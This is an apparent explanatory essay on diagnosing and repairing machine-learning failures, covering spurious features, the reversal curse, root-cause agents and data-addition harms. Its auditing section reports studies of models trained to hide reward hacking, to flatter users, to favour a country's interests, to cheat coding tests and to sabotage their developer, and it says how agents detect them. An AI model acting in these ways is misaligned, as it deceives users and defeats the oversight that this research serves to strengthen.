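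The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Each saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For the model with wrong labels, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1 across three types of heat map. For the model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Although the first model's maps were less informative, people rejected it more firmly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They might do worse with X-rays, where most people can't recognise a wrong answer.

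In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as faulty if adding the feature to other images changed its answer to the class associated with that feature more than 85% of the time. The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, warning only some of them beforehand about possible spurious features.

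| What people saw besides the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept test rejected the faulty model. The concept test measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, so someone has to suspect the tag before testing for it. Heat maps and the concept test both did poorly at detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

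Heat maps also highlighted a feature that the model ignored. For dog pictures with an added tag, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. With the simplest method, the similarity was 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it. Adding or removing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes gives much better evidence, and the researchers used this test to decide which models were faulty.

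*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and argues that some types of explanation may detect a spurious feature nobody has named in advance. It also proposes a single way to score all types of explanation.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a similar exercise with a language model. They trained it to pursue reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to identify the objective, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show which kind of access matters most, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it has learned the answer.

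Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore tested an AI agent on the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activations. It found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and reading the activations were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be lower on other models.

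*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests whether an auditor can tell when a classifier has been manipulated. When the auditor saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, the detection score stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many inputs were used. Access to the output scores added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, bringing the score to about 0.69. Using more than about 100 inputs brought little further improvement.

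*AuditBench* seems to contradict this. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needed no access to activations, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

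That tool worked partly because it recovered information about the training data from the models' outputs. It succeeded most often, in 83% to 87% of runs, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Such models tend to continue a text in the style of those documents. A related tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation. One model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to discover that the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. None of the agents in *AuditBench* could search the training data directly, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much that would have helped.

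Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Models of the hardest type had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then were trained more strongly not to confess. Nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate on these models.

Even when a tool finds the right evidence, the agents may not recognise it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. An interpretability tool picked out activations related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

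A model that doesn't hide its behaviour is easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test in which a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The chance of guessing all five correctly is 1 in 32, so this is fairly good evidence, but only about saboteurs that don't try to hide.

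### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read from a model's activations because brief training created them. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for surprising responses, edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. In one case, a function's misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding error, so renaming the parameters should prevent it.

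Other agents then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading activations. The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games, but here none improved the predictions. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

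This result weakens the case for using activation-reading tools as evidence of causes. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and that the tools may do better on complex ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. They still recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. When a team can rerun the model, editing the prompt is a more direct test.

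### AI systems as root-cause investigators

Companies also use AI agents to diagnose ordinary software and data failures. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) planted faults in working data pipelines. For example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the exchange rates used several steps earlier in the pipeline are a day old. No error message appears, so the agent has to trace the figure back to its source. Investigators can easily mistake such faults for a weakness in a model that uses the data, as with the hospital readmission model that Singh and colleagues studied.

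Seven commercial models named the right cause in 48% of cases on average. In about 18% of those correct answers, the model had inspected less than half of the path from the fault to the symptom, so about 39% of all diagnoses were both right and well supported. The benchmark accepts only one path for each fault, so some of the correct answers it counts as poorly supported may have had good evidence from outside that path.

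An investigator can fail because it lacks knowledge of the system or because it follows a bad procedure. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) separated these two causes using records of failures in online services. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, received the same evidence every time, with or without a five-step procedure and with or without rules about which measurements indicate which fault. The rules came from failures in a different deployment of the same service.

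| | With the procedure | Without the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rules | 11 of 78 solved | 22 of 78 solved |
| With the rules | 28 of 78 solved | 33 of 78 solved |

The gain from 11 to 28 was statistically significant. Rules written from only the list of possible faults and measurements helped much less, which suggests that the agent lacked specific knowledge of how faults appear in this system. The procedure seems to have made results worse, although those differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests. One of its steps favoured the anomaly that began first, and with only that step removed, the agent got eight more cases right.

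To find the rules, Gopal and Krishnan gave a second agent the correct answer and asked it to trace the evidence back to the cause. They warn that an agent that knows the answer can convincingly link the evidence to that cause even when the evidence alone would not have singled it out. People who investigate a failure after hearing the company's explanation run the same risk.

### When a backup hides the cause

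Many of the tests so far change one thing and check whether the failure disappears. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, a position paper on robots controlled by large neural networks, explains why this can wrongly rule out the true cause. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the test would wrongly rule out her throw as the cause.

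The theory of actual causation handles this by freezing the backup. X is an actual cause of a failure if three conditions hold:

1. X and the failure both happened.
2. Changing X would have prevented the failure if some set W of other components had kept the values they really had. W may be empty.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw was an actual cause.

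Ko applies this to a simulated robot that starts 2 metres from a person and moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The failure is coming within 0.3 metres. Its acceleration is

a = −2h(1 − s) + g, with g = 4 × max(0, 1 − v)

Here h is 1 when the robot detects a person, s suppresses braking, v is the robot's speed, and g speeds the robot up when v falls below 1 metre per second. The fault is that s is stuck at 1, so the robot never brakes.

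| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Too close after 1.7 seconds |
| s = 0 for one step | Too close 0.1 seconds later |
| s = 0 throughout | Slows to 0.5 m/s, too close after 3.3 seconds |
| g = 0 throughout | No difference, because g was already 0 |
| s = 0 and g = 0 throughout | Stops after about 0.25 metres |

In the third case, braking of −2 balances the drive of 4(1 − v) when v is 0.5, so the robot never stops. An investigator who changed each component separately would conclude that neither s nor g mattered. Freezing g at its real value of 0 shows that s was an actual cause. A probe would show that the robot had detected the person, but not why it failed to brake.

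In this theory, a cause also has a degree of responsibility, 1/k, where k is the smallest number of components that an investigator must change or freeze to reveal the cause's effect. For s, k is 2, so the responsibility is 1/2. With ten backups to freeze, it would be 1/11.

Ko does not test the method on a real robot model. The method requires a simulator that replays the incident accurately, and a search for backups among what may be millions of components. Freezing can also create situations that would never arise, such as a robot that slows down without its drive reacting. To prevent the failure, engineers have to change both components, whichever one they call the cause.

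Faults in training can hide each other in the same way. Suppose the skin classifier was trained with too few photographs of dark skin and with the faulty "biopsied" label, and either fault alone would make it miss the same melanomas. Neither adding photographs nor correcting the labels would help on its own, so a team that tries only one repair at a time may reject both diagnoses. The team could avoid this mistake by also trying both repairs together.

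### The reversal curse

A language model that learns from its training text that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone often can't say who Mary Stone's husband is. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. According to *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025), Berglund's team found it both by questioning existing models and by fine-tuning models on new facts. One of their datasets describes invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey through Time". Because these people appear nowhere else, the researchers could control the order in which they presented each fact to a model.

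A fair test also needs a relation with a clear inverse, such as wife and husband. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", so a model may be correct not to infer the reverse.

Researchers have proposed three main diagnoses, and each has a repair that works.

#### The order of the data

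If the text never gives the fact in reverse, the simplest diagnosis is a data gap. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues proposed reverse training, which adds copies of the training text with its segments in reverse order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with artificial facts in which training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. The paper still identifies left-to-right prediction, not missing data, as the root cause, even though a change to the data repaired the failure.

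#### The left-to-right objective

Language models usually learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. For a fact with first name A, relation R and second name B, the loss is

−ln p(A) − ln p(R | A) − ln p(B | A, R)

No term in the training objective rewards predicting A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributed the reversal curse partly to the training objective. In 2024, Kitouni and colleagues called the general problem the "factorization curse". The probability of a sentence can be broken down in many orders, but ordinary training teaches only one.

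*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary training with two alternatives. In masked language modelling, the model predicts hidden tokens anywhere in a sentence, using the text on both sides. In the other method, the model still predicts from left to right, but it first sees a copy of the sentence with some tokens hidden. The test facts appeared only forwards during training, while most or many of the other facts appeared in both directions.

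| Reverse accuracy | Ordinary training | Masked language modelling | Masked copy first | First name never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The most informative result is in the last column, where the researchers kept the masking but never hid the first name. The models saw the same facts without having to recover A from B, and reverse accuracy fell to zero. The two masking methods are harder to compare with each other, because on the last two datasets the researchers used them with different pretrained models of very different sizes.

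This evidence does not refute the data diagnosis, because reversing sentences and masking both train the model to predict A from B. Reversing changes the text, which adds the term −ln p(A | B, R⁻¹) to the ordinary loss, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation, such as "husband" for "wife". Masking changes the objective, adding −ln p(A | R, B).

#### How the model represents a person

Wang and Sun instead blame the representation. They gave each person and relation a single learned vector in place of a name, then trained standard transformers to predict the second person in each fact. The models saw many facts in both directions but the test facts in only one. With 50,000 people in the two-way facts, the models scored 0.94 to 0.95 on reversed test facts, on a measure that gives 1 for a correct first guess and 1/2 for a correct second guess. When each person had a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0%.

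They propose two reasons. One is inconsistency, meaning that the model represents Mary Stone differently when it reads her name and when it predicts it. The other is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another with a similar name. If a and b are the vectors for two people, and α and β are the activations their names produce, one training step changes a by

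Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss and η the step size. The first term is the correction that a needs, and the second is a spillover from b. If α and β both have length 1 and α·β is 0.5, half of b's correction also lands on a.

To test this, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts a representation of the next person instead of the next token. It could reverse facts, but the deeper versions' scores fell to near zero when 20 people shared each first or last name. Adding a memory layer that stores each name almost separately improved the results considerably. The same layer did not help an ordinary transformer, so Wang and Sun regard inconsistency as the main obstacle.

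The design is weaker evidence for the binding account than the first experiment because it also changes the training objective. It requires the boundaries between names to be known in advance, and Wang and Sun acknowledge that their solution is tailored to this task.

#### Why the repairs do not settle the dispute

Each successful repair proves only that its change was enough under that experiment's conditions. Wang and Sun's first experiment refutes the strong claim that a transformer trained in the usual direction can never infer the reverse of a fact. It does not rule out the weaker claim that left-to-right prediction causes the failure when people have ordinary names.

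*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that training a simplified transformer only on forward facts leaves the parameters needed for the reverse at zero, so the correct answer scores no higher than the others. This is compatible with Wang and Sun's result because the theorem does not cover their models, which had seen other facts in both directions.

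The scoring test shows why all three diagnoses remain plausible. On text that contains only the forward fact, a model that can reverse it and one that can't may have exactly the same loss. As in CoinRun, two behaviours score equally well in training, and changing the data, the objective or the architecture can determine which one the model learns. When people have ordinary names, the usual training almost always produces a model that can't reverse the fact.

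A repair can also succeed without giving the model the understanding it seems to have. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a fact and its reverse remained far apart in their repaired models' activations. In models trained with the masked copy, a linear probe could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The models had apparently learned the fact and its reverse as separate entries. This supports Wang and Sun's complaint that such repairs sidestep the problem, although a linear probe could have missed a more complicated link.

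#### Where the failure stands in 2026

The dispute is still open, but the 2026 papers agree more than their titles suggest. In controlled tests, models given ordinary next-token training on facts stated in one direction still fail almost completely to recall them in reverse, including a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters. Training the model to predict the first name from the second often succeeds. It is still unclear whether any practical method can make a model store a fact once and use it in both directions.

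The failure is less complete in widely used models, partly because text about well-known people often states a fact in both orders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, most models could recognise reversed answers that they often failed to produce. Models handle reversal much better when the fact is in the prompt, so a team can often work around the problem by having the system look up the relevant text before it answers.

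## Choosing a remedy from the diagnosis

If a model learns "A is B" but can't infer "B is A", its team can choose the easiest repair that works without settling why the model fails. For most other failures, the choice depends more on the diagnosis, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause usually wastes effort and can make the system worse.

### From diagnosis to repair

| Diagnosis | Repair | Check that would show it worked |
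|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | Collect examples of the failing kind | Errors fall on new cases of that kind, and fall less if the team adds the same number of ordinary examples |
| Missing measurement | Add a sensor, a test or a variable | Errors fall with the same number of examples, mainly on cases that used to look alike |
| Representational limit | Change the architecture, the input format or the training method | The new design succeeds on the data that defeated the old one, with several random seeds |
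| Information encoded but unused | Move the cutoff, or retrain the later layers | Errors fall most on new cases where a probe had found the information |
| Open choice between models | Add examples or a training rule that only the right behaviour satisfies | Copies trained from many seeds all pass the stress test |
| Wrong objective | Change the label, loss or reward | An independent measure of the real goal improves, with the data and architecture unchanged |

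The control for missing examples matters because extra training of any kind may help a little. The new cases should also require the model to use what it has learned. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) found that language models memorised new facts almost perfectly during fine-tuning but often failed at tasks that relied on them, especially those that chained facts together. Moving the models' own activations from one layer to another recovered much of the lost performance, so the models probably didn't need more copies of the same facts.

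When a measurement is missing, adding examples can make the problem look bigger. *Data-IQ* (2022), which sorts the rows of a dataset by how well a model can predict them, found that the share of ambiguous rows grew as the dataset did. A larger group of patients is more likely to include two with the same recorded features but different outcomes.

Fixing a representational limit may take a new architecture, such as a search system that stores a vector for every token, but changing the input format is often quicker. *GlitchPatch* (2026) splits text containing "glitch tokens", which language models handle badly, into different tokens without changing the model's parameters. Across five models and three tasks, average accuracy on such text rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. More training text containing those tokens might also have helped.

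If the model already encodes the information, adding pictures or documents is a poor first choice. Veikherman and colleagues recommend improving how vision-language models find and use the visual evidence they already encode. Moving a cutoff takes minutes, so a team should try that before retraining any layers.

When the training data is consistent with several models, the remedy is to add something that rules out the wrong ones, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in different places. Releasing the best of 50 trained copies is only a stopgap, because the next retraining could again produce a wrong one.

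When the objective is wrong, the cleanest repair is to change only the label, as the health programme did when it replaced cost with a mixture of cost and illness. Without an independent check, the team may have just swapped one proxy for another.

### When added data makes a model worse

Collecting more data is the most common response to a failure, but it can make a model less accurate for some patients. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this effect with four public collections of chest X-rays. They trained one classifier on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second one, then tested both classifiers on new images from both hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and recorded the lowest of the four figures. In 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses,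 adding the second hospital's data lowered that figure, even though the test included that hospital's patients.

The likely reason is a new spurious feature, the hospital an image came from. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so a model that recognises the hospital has a clue to the diagnosis. A network could tell some of the collections apart almost perfectly from only an 8-by-8-pixel patch. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom this shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the others.

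Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the disease was equally common in both. This improved 45 of the 47 bad combinations, but only 33 of them beat the model trained on one hospital. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded data.

A misplaced cutoff may have caused some of the lost accuracy. A model trained on a smaller share of sick patients will classify fewer people as sick, and the losses were usually worst when the added hospital had less disease. Moving the cutoff might have recovered some of that accuracy.

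*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) scores classifiers on how well they rank abnormal images above normal ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on data from a Canadian breast-screening programme scored 0.737. Adding biopsied cases from one outside collection lowered the score to 0.644, adding cases from another lowered it to 0.640, and adding both lowered it to 0.620. A cutoff can't explain these drops, because the score depends only on how the images are ranked.

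All the outside images were abnormal, and all the normal images came from the Canadian programme. During training, a model could therefore classify every outside image correctly by recognising where it came from. A classifier using the same image features identified the source almost perfectly. Neither outside collection had normal screening exams, so the researchers couldn't test whether adding them would have prevented the harm.

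The skin clinic could easily make the same mistake. If it bought 500 photographs of melanomas on dark skin from another hospital, and no photographs of harmless moles, its classifier might learn to recognise the other hospital's camera. The clinic should buy both kinds from the same source.

Extra data can help or hurt, depending on its source. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted intensive-care deaths at 12 hospitals, training on 1,500 patients from each. They rated two hospitals as more similar when a classifier had more trouble telling their records apart. For one hospital, the ranking score was 0.842 with its own data, 0.855 after adding data from the three most similar hospitals and 0.826 after adding data from the three least similar. With a mixture of data from all the hospitals, the score was again 0.842.

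These differences are small for a test set of 400 patients, and the similarity measure was only weakly related to performance across all pairs of hospitals (a correlation of −0.30). Comparing the patients' age, race and sex was no better a guide. Adding data from the three similar hospitals also lowered accuracy for the worst-served group from 75% to 50%, though Shen and colleagues suspect that this is due to small samples. A team can use the measure to shortlist sources, but it still has to train with and without each one and check the results by group.

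The size of the training set is also a poor guide to how well a repair works in language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised 1,601 methods for correcting faults such as social bias. For most faults, methods that used more training data scored no better. The methods also differed in other ways, so adding data to any one of them might still have helped.

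### Rebalancing cannot replace a missing group

A team may prefer to make better use of the data it has, for instance by giving rare groups more weight. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using over 10,000 trained models. It also tested rebalancing a network's last layer and its earlier layers separately. The figures below show the percentage-point change in accuracy for the worst-served group, compared with ordinary training.

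| Main problem in the training data | Last layer rebalanced | Earlier layers rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious feature predicts the label | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Some labels are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Some groups are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Some groups are absent | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The gains are large when the network has probably learned useful features but the last layer weighs them badly. If a group is absent from the training data, there are no examples of it to reweight. A few methods did somewhat better than these averages, but on one dataset with absent groups, the best method raised worst-group accuracy only from 27.7% to 33.1%, which is still poor.

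Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently helped the worst-served groups. This doesn't contradict the X-ray results, because general pretraining doesn't tie the source of an image to a diagnosis.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, so more of their predictions of that class were wrong. A skin classifier repaired this way might catch more melanomas but also send many more people with harmless moles to a dermatologist. The clinic has to decide whether the extra referrals are acceptable before it counts the repair as a success.

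### Repairs that move the fault

A model may rely on several spurious features at once, and removing one can expose another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this in a simplified classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature. Suppose the skin classifier gives a melanoma 2 points for its texture. A ruler in the photograph adds 3 points, and its absence subtracts 3. Surgical ink adds 2 points, and its absence subtracts 2. The classifier labels the lesion "malignant" if the total is positive.

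- A melanoma with ink but no ruler scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the classifier catches it.
- After the team removes the reliance on ink, the same melanoma scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier misses it.
- After the team also removes the reliance on rulers, it scores 2, and the classifier catches it again.

The ink had been making up for the missing ruler. Alavi proves that in this simplified setting, accuracy for the worst-off group never falls as the team removes more spurious features, although accuracy for other groups can. Experiments with deep image networks showed the same pattern. A team that sees one group's accuracy fall after a repair should therefore look for a second spurious feature before undoing the repair.

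The repair data can also be faulty. One way to stop a model relying on rulers is to edit them out of the photographs and train on the edited versions with the original labels. If an edit also changes the mole, the label may become wrong. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Penalising large weights during training made the model more tolerant of bad edits, and real data are rarely as clean as the simulated data. Even so, somebody should inspect a random sample of the edits.

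Rewards have the same problem. Language models trained with human feedback often write long answers because raters tend to prefer them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. The model wrote shorter answers, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right. The penalty caused these side effects, since the same training without it changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

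Developers often test such a fix by scoring a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these scores can't show whether the fix removed a fault or moved it, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in the collection. The retrained model will write different answers, and the new fault may appear only in those. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend testing the answers a model writes after optimisation on the corrected reward, and tracking several traits, such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

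*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four techniques for reducing social bias on ten language models and found similar side effects. Reducing one kind of bias, such as racial bias, often increased another kind or made the models' text less coherent.

A repair can also be too narrow. Model editing, for example, changes some of a language model's parameters to replace a single fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated questions, where the new answer should not appear, and concluded that most of the edits' apparent success came from shortcuts that tied certain words to an answer without changing what the model could infer from the fact.

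### When a diagnostic test is worth its cost

Diagnosis takes time that the team could spend on repairs. In a hypothetical example, a failure has a 50% chance of coming from the data, a 20% chance of coming from the representation and a 30% chance of coming from the objective. Repairing the data takes 4 weeks, the representation 20 weeks and the objective 2 weeks, and each repair works only on its own cause.

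Without a test, the team tries one repair after another until the failure stops. The best order ranks the repairs by their chance of success per week of work, which puts the objective first (30% / 2 = 15% per week), the data second (50% / 4 = 12.5%), and the representation last (20% / 20 = 1%). The team always spends 2 weeks on the objective, then 4 on the data if the objective was not the cause, and another 20 on the representation only if it is at fault.

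| Plan | Average time in weeks |
|---|---|
| Objective, then data, then representation | 2 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.8 |
| Data, then objective, then representation | 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 9.0 |
| Perfect one-week test, then the right repair | 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 |
| Perfect one-day test of the objective only | 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.6 |

The perfect test saves 2.2 weeks of repair work and takes one week, so it is worth doing. If it took longer than 2.2 weeks, the team should skip it and start on the repairs. The saving comes entirely from avoiding needless short repairs: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 weeks on the objective and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 weeks on the data. The test saves no time on the 20-week rebuild, because even without the test the team would start it only after ruling out the other causes.

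The one-day test does as well as the full one because it settles the first question. Scoring right and wrong outputs under the training objective may take about a day.

Real tests make mistakes, so suppose the one-week test is right 80% of the time and otherwise points to each of the two wrong causes equally often. It points to the data in 45% of cases: 40% where the data are the cause, 2% where the representation is and 3% where the objective is. Trying the data first, then the objective, then the representation adds 0.45 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 2.3 weeks to the average. When the test points to the representation, the team should still try the two short repairs first, and these cases add 4.5 weeks. Cases where it points to the objective add 1.3 weeks. The total is 8.1 weeks, or 9.1 with the test, which is worse than not testing.

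The example assumes that a failed repair does no harm and that the team can tell at once whether a repair has worked. If added data may damage the model, or patients are at risk during each attempt, a test is worth more than these figures show. The example also assumes a single cause. If there may be two, the team should keep each harmless repair in place while it tries the next, because repairs can interact. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) corrected three defects in a widely used set of scanned documents. Accuracy after all three corrections was 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points higher than expected from their separate effects.

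Some direct evidence supports diagnosing a failure before choosing a remedy. *What Changed?* (2026) simulated models whose data changed over time and compared several responses to an alarm, including retraining on 2,000 new labels. When the relation between inputs and labels had changed, a policy that diagnosed the change before acting was up to 25.8 percentage points more accurate than never retraining. When only the inputs had changed, the policy left the model unchanged, whereas automatic retraining would have used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy by 0.2 points.

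In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) matched repairs to individual errors. They asked vision-language models factual questions about pictures, such as where the insect shown is native to. They used probes to predict whether a model would fail because of a poor image, an unfamiliar subject, a missing fact or a fact it could not recall. GPT-5 then supplied the matching help, such as a cleaner image or the missing information. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points.

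The gain doesn't show that matching the help to the diagnosis mattered, because the researchers did not try mismatched help or give every question the same help. The largest share of the gain usually came from questions where GPT-5 supplied relevant facts, and supplying them might have worked just as well without any diagnosis. The probes were also barely better than chance at distinguishing facts the model lacked from facts it had but failed to recall.

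### Verifying a repair

The cases that prompted a repair are a poor test of it because the team may have fitted the repair to them. The team needs new cases with the same failure mechanism. For the skin classifier, these might be new patients with melanomas on dark skin, photographed at a clinic that supplied no training images. Cases that share only the symptom can mislead the team, and the regulator's query into Waymo's school-bus recall faces the same difficulty.

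A short run of successes is weak evidence that a repair worked. If a repaired system gets 60 out of 60 fresh cases right, its true failure rate could still be almost 5%, because a system that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 60 cases in a row (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). For rare failures, the team may have to stage or simulate cases to get enough.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes the standard checks researchers use after editing a fact in a language model. They test whether the model gives the new fact, whether it still does when they reword the question, and whether its answers about unrelated facts stay the same. Newer tests add questions that require the model to reason from the new fact.

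To check whether a repair has hurt performance elsewhere, the team should run the old and new versions on the same cases and count the answers in each group that went from right to wrong. A repair that fixes 100 cases and breaks 60 looks like a gain of 40, even if all 60 come from one group of patients. GlitchPatch reports that accuracy on the text next to each repaired token changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

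After release, the clinic will learn about missed melanomas only months later, if at all. It could send a small random sample of low-scoring moles to a dermatologist to get an early estimate of how many melanomas the classifier still misses. If the inputs change, the team can use the method of Leest and colleagues to estimate how much the classifier's performance has dropped. If outcomes later show that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) offers a way to find the few variables responsible. Knowing those variables helps the team choose between collecting new data, repairing the pipeline and adding new variables.

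### What to do while the cause is unknown

People may be at risk throughout the weeks of diagnosis and repair. Interim measures require knowing where the system fails, but not why.

The simplest remedy is to restrict use. The clinic could stop using the classifier on dark skin and refer those patients directly, just as Austin's schools asked Waymo to keep its cars away at pick-up and drop-off times. If nobody can describe the failing group, the restriction has to be broader. A milder version is to set the system to withhold predictions when its confidence is low, which Vo and colleagues note improves correctness but reduces coverage. Withholding low-confidence predictions won't help with melanomas that the classifier scores as harmless with high confidence.

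Rolling back to an earlier version is fast, and OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o before it knew which change had made the model sycophantic. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacked the fault. If the skin classifier was never trained on enough images of dark skin, every earlier version will miss the same melanomas. The team should test the old version on the failing cases before restoring it, and keep a copy of the faulty version for the investigation.

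Human review works whatever the cause, provided the reviewers can recognise the errors. If dermatologists looked at every low-scoring mole on dark skin and caught three quarters of the melanomas among them, the clinic would miss 10 in 100 melanomas instead of 40. The dermatologists would also have to examine many harmless moles. The clinic should measure how many melanomas the reviewers catch, because people make mistakes too, as Waymo's remote agent did in Austin. It should continue the review until the repaired classifier has passed its checks on new patients.
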